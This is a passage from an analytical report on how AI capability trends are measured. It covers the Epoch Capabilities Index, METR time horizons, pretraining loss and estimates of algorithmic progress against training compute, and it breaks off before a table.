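Anthropic's monthly spending on reinforcement learning would be the most useful figure. A steep rise in the second half of 2025 would favour nostalgebraist's explanation, and a smooth trend would count against it. METR has seen data of this kind, but it isn't public. Pretraining loss would also help. If Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gained ability with little change in loss, as o3 did, the gains came mainly from later training. Agents could improve both pretraining and later training, so a fall in loss would not show that they caused the gains.

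Each explanation also implies a different future curve. A larger class of model would cause one jump, after which scores would rise at the old pace. Reinforcement learning would produce a new, steeper straight line, if OpenAI's record is a guide. Help from agents should grow as the agents improve, so the line should keep bending upwards unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. A slope of 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and 2 times by the autumn would fit the upward bend, but these figures rest on a handful of scores.

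OpenAI provides another check, since its researchers have had capable coding agents too. Its best score rose by 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, so the pace barely changed. From GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year. If the autumn's shift in the scale accounts for 2 or 3 points of the total rise between those two models, the pace was 16 to 18 points a year. So far the public index shows no clear second speed-up at OpenAI of the kind that agents should have caused.

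OpenAI's pretraining loss started to fall faster around March 2026, but that break also has an ordinary explanation, a backlog of human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model it finished that spring combined two years of research. Solving the scaling problem would have released the backlog all at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis. A similar backlog at Anthropic could have caused its late-2025 break.

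## Whether the choice of scale and benchmarks creates the trend

The best models' scores would rise on any sensible scale, because newer models beat older ones on most tests. The shape of the rise is less certain, because benchmark results establish the order of the models much more firmly than the size of the gaps between them. A straight line, or a bend in 2024, is meaningful only if a point represents as much ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

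### The same order on a different scale

Take four imaginary record-setting models, each released a year after the last:

| Year | Original score | Exponential scale | Square-root scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 135 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 150 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 165 | 8 | 6.7 |

On the original scale, scores rise by a steady 15 points a year. On the exponential scale, 2^((score − 120)/15), the value doubles every year. On the square-root scale, √(score − 120), progress slows almost at once. All three scales rank the models in the same order. A change of scale that stretches some gaps and shrinks others but preserves the order is called a monotone rescaling.

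A straight line on the ECI becomes exponential growth on METR's time horizon, because the 2025 paper's conversion between them is exponential. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of about 290 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of about 720 minutes. If minutes measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Rescaling the scores can also remove a bend in the trend. On Epoch's fitted line for the 2024 speed-up, the slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at a score of about 129. Counting each point below 129 as 1.87 points makes the line straight without changing any rankings.

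### Why ability may have no natural unit

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, meaning that a one-point difference represents the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale. Getting from a test result to a claim about ability takes two inferences, one from the result to the trait the test measures and one from that trait to what people mean by "capable". Roughly correct inferences are enough to support a ranking, but a claim about the size of a gap requires both to be almost exact. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

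Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Designers of traditional IQ tests fit people's ranks to a bell curve, so the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by definition. In the ECI, the logistic curve sets the gaps, and a differently shaped curve would give different ones. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and going from 27% to 88% counts as three.

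When Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the two correlated at about 0.97, and the charts looked much alike. The order of the models therefore accounts for most of what a reader sees in an ECI chart. Ranks would still be a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a company that split one large improvement into 100 small releases would appear to be improving rapidly.

Lewis concedes that some scales are clearly worse than others. People can roughly rank the large gaps between models as well as the models themselves, and nobody would defend using the ECI raised to the power of 250. But a scale can be better than an absurd one like that and still not be accurate enough to measure a change in slope.

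An earlier post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking specific milestones, comparing sample outputs side by side, or using data on adoption and what people will pay. Lewis also thinks economic measures are the least bad. But these measures have problems too. A commenter on Lewis's essay points out that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

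### What the logistic curve can say in reply

The equation behind the index does give a point a concrete meaning. Rearranged, it is

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so a gain of Δ in ability multiplies the odds on a benchmark by exp(αΔ), regardless of the model's starting ability. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by about 8, whether the model goes from 130 to 140 or from 150 to 160. On an exponential scale, the effect of a given gain on the odds would depend on the starting ability.

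Data can also count against a choice of curve. Lewis notes that chess ratings once used the normal curve but switched to the logistic curve because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted.

The multiplier differs between benchmarks, which weakens the reply. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same 10 points multiply the odds by only 2.2. The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, gives every question the same slope, so a gain in ability has the same effect on the odds for every question. The ECI can't use the Rasch model because the slopes of real benchmarks differ too much.

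A bigger weakness is that few benchmarks cover the whole range of ability, so the gap between 110 and 120 comes mostly from different benchmarks than the gap between 150 and 160. To compare the two gaps, Epoch has to assume that scores on every benchmark rise with ability along the same S-shaped curve, only shifted and stretched. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them, and a curved trend could fit as well as a straight one. Even if the assumption held perfectly, a point on the scale would measure the odds of doing well on benchmarks, which need not rise at the same rate as usefulness or danger.

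### One flaw behind both speed-ups

Growth in both the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024, and Lewis suggests that the same flaw could have caused both accelerations. Around that time, researchers released many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at.

A change in benchmarks could create an apparent speed-up. Suppose that models' knowledge improves by a steady 8 points a year and their reasoning by a steady 16. An index built from knowledge tests rises by 8 points a year. If reasoning tests then replace the knowledge tests, the index rises by 16 points a year, although neither skill has sped up. The index would keep rising at the faster rate, so the fact that scores kept climbing quickly in 2025 and 2026 doesn't rule out this explanation.

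Lewis's main evidence is that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls the fitted slopes towards zero. The mathematics index that Epoch AI used to check the speed-up has only one benchmark from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later ones. WeirdML, on which Epoch found no speed-up, is a single benchmark with a low slope, so it could not have a switch from low-slope to high-slope benchmarks.

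METR's tasks are similarly divided, with very short software actions making up about the easiest quarter and longer projects making up most of the rest. The best models' raw success rate starts to climb faster at about 25%, when they have solved the short tasks. A long project is like a series of short actions that must all succeed. If a project has ten steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% increases the project's success rate from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up as models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

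Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the steep slopes may have a less troubling explanation. Most results come from recent models, which score around 150. Benchmarks much easier or harder than that level have many results near 0% or 100%, or too few results to fit a curve reliably, so their estimated slopes may be low for that reason alone.

A steep slope also doesn't inflate estimated ability by itself, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope and converts a given rise in score into a smaller gain in ability when the slope is steep. The distortion occurs only if the mix of skills changes. The obvious test is to refit the index on only the older or only the newer benchmarks. Lewis didn't try this, expecting that the smaller amount of data would hide any bend, whether real or an artifact.

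Anthropic's scores allow a rough test of whether the scale itself has a kink near 129. If it does, every company's trend should steepen by a factor of about 1.87 when its models pass that score. Anthropic's models passed it in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gained about 11 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 13 a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1, which is a much smaller change. Claude 2's score is uncertain enough that the true change could be larger, but the comparison is still evidence against a simple kink. It is weaker evidence against a change in the mix of skills, which would affect companies differently depending on what their models do well.

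### Changing the benchmarks and the curve

Ho and colleagues tested how much their slope depended on the choice of benchmarks. They refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks, and recalculated the yearly gain. The median was 0.54 Rosetta units a year (95% interval 0.43 to 0.64), almost the same as the main estimate of 0.55. In ECI points, that is about 13 a year (10 to 15).

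No small group of benchmarks is therefore responsible for the overall rise. But removing benchmarks at random leaves the mix of old and new benchmarks, or of knowledge and reasoning, about the same on average, so the test can't detect the flaw Lewis describes. It also checks only the average slope, not the ratio between the slopes before and after 2024.

The researchers then replaced the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

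score = α(C − D), limited to values between 0 and 1

Ho and colleagues conclude that this fits the data about as well as the logistic curve. It explains 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and has a slightly smaller average squared error, but the logistic curve has better AIC and BIC values.

The tie matters for the trend because the two curves give different sizes for the gaps between models. Suppose a model goes from 50% to 80% on a benchmark and its successor reaches 98%. The second gain is 1.8 times as large as the first on the logistic curve, but only 0.6 times as large on the straight line. The difference should be smaller in the full index, where the successor still scores mid-range on other benchmarks. The paper compares only how well the curves fit and gives no yearly slope for the straight-line version.

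The researchers' third test concerned companies tuning models to particular benchmarks or publishing only flattering results. They counted a benchmark as a target if any of eight major developers had ever reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. They estimated every model's ability separately on the nine reported benchmarks and the ten unreported ones.

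Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about 3 ECI points or two and a half months of progress. Comparing this gap with the gaps from many random splits of the benchmarks gave p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a real effect. It also compares average levels, but inflation steepens a trend only if it grows over time. Growth from zero to 0.12 units over two years would add 0.06 units a year, about a tenth of the slope, which is too little to create the trend or double its pace. However, companies could also have trained on tasks that resemble the unreported benchmarks, which would raise scores on both groups.

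### More than one kind of ability

A single number can describe a model well only if its abilities rise together, and they mostly do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-number statistical model explains 81% of the variation on average. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

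Greg Burnham found the same pattern in a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that looked for the few underlying dimensions that best explain the scores. According to Ho and colleagues, two dimensions account for most of the variation. The first is close to general ability. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. A company whose models are strong in one area can therefore move up or down the index when Epoch adds benchmarks, even if its models stay the same.

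A Bayesian version of the index published in 2026 goes further and gives each test-taker four abilities. A benchmark has its own weight for each, and the weighted sum goes into the usual S-curve:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, the θs are the four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights and d is its difficulty. The researchers didn't choose the four axes in advance. They named each after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

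| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Recent trend of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual physics test | No sign of slowing |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology tests | No sign of slowing |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | Possibly speeding up |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Unknown, because no frontier model has taken the defining tests |

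The four-axis model predicts left-out scores far better than a single axis does. Some of that advantage comes from including human test-takers, who range from average people to committees of experts. Most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both groups.

The pace probably differs between the axes, but it is hard to say by how much. Each axis has its own unit, so their slopes can't be compared directly. The human groups provide a rough way to compare them. In August 2026, the best AI models were at about the level of a skilled generalist on both the fluid and agentic axes. At recent rates, they would pass a committee of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027, but wouldn't pass top human performers on the fluid axis until mid-2028. This comparison is fragile because four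 of the ten runs of the statistical model placed the human groups at quite different levels.

The data are also sparse for so many abilities. The average test-taker has about six scores, and only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test have a result. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. One such assumption is that each new model in a family tends to beat the one before it, by more if more time has passed. Part of the upward slope therefore comes from this assumption, unlike in the ECI, where the fit uses no dates. The recent rates also cover only the previous 18 months, so they don't show whether any single skill sped up in 2024.

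### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure of progress that needs no suite of benchmarks. A language model reads a text it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct next token)

where N is the number of tokens. Lower is better. Perplexity is exp(loss), so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

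In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's internal record and proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for newer models. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

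METR fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Plotting perplexity instead of loss, which is its logarithm, would lower the ratio only to a little over 6, so the choice hardly matters.

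The decline behind the slow early slope was uneven. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, nearly the whole decline the line shows from 2022 to the end of 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little further change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's best ECI score rose by 29 points.

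Loss also has measurement problems. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

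Differences in training data can also skew comparisons of loss on a fixed text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) decided against comparing their models this way because they had trained them on different data. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's will predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no better at anything else.

Loss doesn't solve the units problem either. It measures prediction in a natural unit, but nobody knows how much ability a drop of 0.1 brings. Lewis compares it to reaction time in people, which is easy to measure precisely and weakly related to intelligence, though someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted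 which abilities would appear at which loss.

The two measures also bend at different times, loss in early 2026 and the ECI in 2024. METR suggested a possible reason in a December 2026 research note, which it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on the note, models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Better prediction might then not raise benchmark scores as sharply. The backlog of pretraining research that gw describes would explain why loss bends when it does, but not why the ECI has no bend at that time.

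None of this tests the 2024 speed-up directly, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the main thing that changed that year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, stresses this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared openly downloadable reasoning models whose base versions had the same loss. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), and the result was similar for loss on code, on web text and on mixed training data. About half of the progress among these models was therefore not reflected in pretraining loss. OpenAI's loss would have stayed nearly flat through 2024 whether reinforcement learning had truly made models improve faster or new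 benchmarks had only made it look that way.

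## How ability rises with training compute

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because better algorithms and data produce more ability from the same computing power. A line fitted against release date combines these two effects, so researchers also regress ability scores on training compute. Up to 2025, the two effects seem to have contributed about equally. But that split depends on a number that is hard to measure, and it has become much harder to apply since companies began training reasoning models.

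### Straight lines within model families

The finding behind this regression comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The researchers gathered benchmark scores for 77 openly available models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe, such as Meta's LLaMA 2. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This average, which captured nearly 80% of the variation, gave each model its ability number.

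For training compute they used a standard approximation:

F ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Within each family, ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling of compute added about the same amount of ability. The line explained more than 90% of the variation. Open families usually come in only three to five sizes, so a good fit within one family is weak evidence. The pattern is more convincing because Ruan and colleagues saw it in very different families, including BLOOM, trained on many languages, and StarCoder, trained on code. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute.

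### Two steps to a rate of algorithmic progress

Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to their ability scores in the 2025 paper:

C = k log F + b

C is ability in Rosetta units, F is training compute in FLOP, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k measures how much ability rises with compute. Doubling F adds 0.69k to ability, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3k. The intercept b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If two models used the same compute, the one with the higher ability score has the higher b.

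Turning the equation round gives the compute needed for a given ability:

F = exp((C − b) / k)

If b rises by Δb in a year, this amount falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k), which is called the rate of algorithmic progress. The name is a little misleading, because b also rises when companies find better training data.

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models that shared a recipe, so that compute was the main difference between them. They had enough data for three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. At that average, doubling the training compute adds 0.12 units, or almost 3 ECI points, and a tenfold increase adds about 9 points.

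With k fixed, each model's b is its ability minus 0.168 × log F. Ho and colleagues then followed b among the record-setting models with known training compute. They left out distilled models, meaning models trained on the outputs of a larger one. Among the rest, b rose by 0.297 units a year:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. An ability level that took 10^25 FLOP one year would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP the next.

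The estimate is higher for the models with the best b at each date, whether or not they set ability records, with a central value of a factor of 9 per year and a range from 3 to 40. These models include smaller ones that get unusually good results from little compute.

### Why small differences in k matter so much

A lower k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress twice over. More compute then explains less of the gain in ability, so b must have risen more. Each unit of b is also worth more compute, because Δb is divided by a smaller number. If ability rises by g units a year and training compute grows by a factor of G, then Δb = g − k log G, and

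yearly fall in compute needed = exp(g / k) / G

The last column of this table uses the 0.55 units a year from the trend in record-setting models and compute growth of 4.5 times a year:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 3.5× |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 4.7× |
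| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 22× |

The formula comes close to all three published figures even though only k changes between its rows. Differences in k therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the families, and Ho and colleagues had to estimate each k from just four models. The intervals are also too narrow, because they reflect only the scatter of b around its trend and treat each family's k as exact.

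Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result than of the others. They don't know why its k is so low, and they had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the average k would be 0.19 and the formula would give about 4 times a year instead of 6.

### Fitting date and compute together

A single regression on release date and training compute may not reliably separate their effects, because the two rise together. If every model's compute lay exactly on a trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, a k of 0.10 with b rising by 0.40 a year would predict the same scores as a k of 0.20 with b rising by 0.25 a year, because both add up to 0.55 a year. The regression could not distinguish these two cases, although they imply algorithmic progress of 55 times and 3.5 times a year, respectively.

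The regression can produce an estimate because some models used much more or much less compute than was typical for their release date. But these models may be unusual in other ways too. A small model might come from a company with weak methods, or it might have learned from a much larger model.

Ho and colleagues' joint regression gave algorithmic progress of about 20 times a year (95% interval 7 to 40), with ability rising by 0.37 units a year at fixed compute. Together, these imply a k of about 0.12, the same as for LLaMA 3.1. The regression assumes that every company's methods are equally good on a given date. Ho made the same assumption in an earlier paper on algorithmic progress and now calls it clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the earlier paper's estimate.

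Leaving out the date causes the opposite error. A line through all models with known compute has a k of 0.22 (0.19 to 0.24), which is probably too high. Models with more compute tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the slope includes gains from those algorithms. With this k, estimated algorithmic progress is 2.7 times a year among record-setting models (1.1 to 6.5), or 3.5 times among the models with the best b. An estimate of about 3 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for these data.

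Ho and colleagues also compared models directly, without estimating k. They took bands of ability 0.3 units wide and tracked the least compute a model needed to reach each one. That minimum fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Among models with roughly equal compute, ability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4.

The direct method uses so few models that a single pair can badly distort its estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and roughly matched its ability with a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that gain would be a 240-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency.

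### Splitting the yearly gain

The central estimates divide the yearly gain in ability into two nearly equal parts. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, it contributes

0.168 × log 4.5 = 0.25 units a year

and better algorithms and data contribute 0.30. Together they make 0.55, the slope of the frontier against release date. In ECI points, compute adds about 6 a year and algorithms about 7.

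The match confirms only that compute growth of about 4.5 times a year fits the models in the paper. Because b is defined as whatever compute doesn't explain, the two parts must add up to the total whenever the calculation uses the same models throughout. The share of the gain that compute accounts for still depends on k. It is a third with the LLaMA 3.1 value and more than half with the LLaMA 2 value.

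Current estimates of compute growth are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses a figure of about 5. At that rate compute contributes 0.27 units a year, so the higher estimate makes little difference to the result. Across the 90% interval, the contribution ranges from 0.23 to 0.30.

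A bigger problem is that these growth rates describe the largest training runs, and the largest models are not always the best. With a k of 0.168, fivefold annual growth in compute would add 6.4 ECI points a year. That equals the entire slope of Epoch's line for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so better algorithms and data would have contributed nothing, which is hard to believe. More likely, compute grew more slowly among the models that set those records, or GPT-4's score is too high.

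### What the equation misses after 2024

GPT-5 is the clearest problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher. More compute can't explain any of that gain, so b must have risen by at least 0.56 in just over five months. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen at least 28-fold in that time.

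Much of this leap probably came from reinforcement learning. The LLaMA families contain no reasoning models, so their k mostly measures the return on pretraining and is a poor guide to the return on spending more on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 scores 6.6 points higher than its base model, V3, which is about the gain expected from five times the pretraining compute. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in compute efficiency on two science and mathematics benchmarks. Too few companies publish their spending on reinforcement learning for outsiders to fit a trend.

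F also excludes the computing power that reasoning models, especially OpenAI's "Pro" versions, use to produce each answer. Using more of it raises scores without changing training compute, so the improvement appears in the regression as better algorithms.

Distillation hides compute in a similar way. F includes the training of the small model but not of the large one that taught it. According to Epoch AI's essay on AI progress, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Synthetic data, meaning training text that other models write, can have the same effect.

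Ho and colleagues got similar results when they put the distilled models back in. This added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a k of 0.15, and they estimated algorithmic progress at about 5× a year. But companies often don't say whether a model is distilled. Ho and colleagues suspect that even o3, a record-setter, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

F is missing for most of the best recent models. An Epoch researcher explains in a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially new ones. The largest training run with a public estimate is still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI made most of the record-setting reasoning models, and its pretraining compute may hardly have grown during the two-year delay that gw describes.

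The gap in the data greatly affects the estimate of algorithmic progress. The reasoning frontier rises by 14.2 ECI points a year, or 0.60 units. From this, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 7× a year if compute for these models grew fivefold a year, and 35× if it didn't grow. Both figures assume that the LLaMA value of k still applies.

### Newer estimates

Before 2025, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3 times a year. It came from a 2024 paper, also led by Ho, on pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: a guess of 4 times a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 3 times a year, which Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices.

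Progress appears faster among newer models, at least for companies catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each ability level, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and 60-fold a year in a weighted average of the levels. The post forecasts a roughly 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

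Results like these depend on which models they start from. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the result comes from two models, LLaMA 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Such models are easy to match with less compute, so the next efficient model looks like a large advance. The commenter expects the method would agree with earlier work if these two models were excluded.

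In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizon as the measure of ability and got 3.5 times a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. Their estimate is lower than the 20 times that LLaMA 3.1 gives because they used the slower growth in time horizons since 2019, while the ability scores start in 2023. The two results agree about the effect of compute. Whitfill and colleagues found that 1% more training compute raised the time horizon by about 0.45% in the LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which is a k of 0.12 in Rosetta units.

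In February 2026, Ho's best guess was a factor of about 10 per year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho suggests that these numbers are rough. The error bars on the older estimates in Ho's survey run from factors of 1.1 to 300 per year.

If efficiency rose 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Ho suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some design improvements save more compute the larger the model is.

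The best evidence for the effect of scale is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares older and newer designs in training experiments. It estimates a total gain in training efficiency of 3,360 times over about a decade for the largest models of 2023, or roughly 2.2 times a year. The switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For models trained with just 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20 times. These figures should be treated with caution because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23.

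In the regression, an innovation of this kind raises k instead of b. Suppose a new design raises k from 0.15 to 0.17 and performs the same as the old one at 10^21 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, it scores 0.09 units higher, and the old design would need 1.8 times the compute to match it. At 10^26 FLOP, the gap is 0.23 units, and the old design would need 4.6 times the compute. A company that trained larger models with this design would appear to make algorithmic progress every year, even if it made no further innovations. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they had too few models to test for it.

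Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the size of this error depends on how far apart in time the compared methods are. Over ten years, scale increases enormously. AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, when scale has increased only a little, so Davidson thinks the error affects their internal figures much less. No company has published such figures in enough detail to check this.

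A September 2026 study by Patel and Han directly supports the case for data. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

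That is well below 6 or 10 times a year, but the experiment covers only public methods, small models and pretraining. Patel and Han also doubt that the ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity for poor text, while a large one may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. And they think newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show.

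### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute is unlikely to keep growing fivefold a year for long. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top companies could hold so much of that supply within a few years that growth in their compute would have to follow chip production.

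Longer training runs will also stop adding to compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the largest runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, companies would reach that limit around 2027. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

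How much this would slow the growth in ability depends on whether algorithmic progress needs compute too. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Whitfill and colleagues built a mathematical model in which compute for experiments is the only input to better algorithms:

H = f(A × F)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

H is the time horizon, F is training compute and E is the compute spent on experiments. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × F is the effective amount of training compute. λ sets how much progress more experiments bring, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A ends up growing at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

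growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this by plotting time horizon against compute in the LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for how well each model's size suited its amount of training data. The gains still levelled off slightly at the highest levels of compute, so ε may be falling as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive evidence.

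They then applied the equation to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under that plan, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If ε is falling, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

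These dates are already too late, since they start from a doubling time of seven months and METR's newer estimates for models since 2024 are close to three. The link between the two growth rates is more useful, and the same reasoning works for ability scores. The table starts from the central estimates of 0.25 units a year from compute and 0.30 from algorithms:

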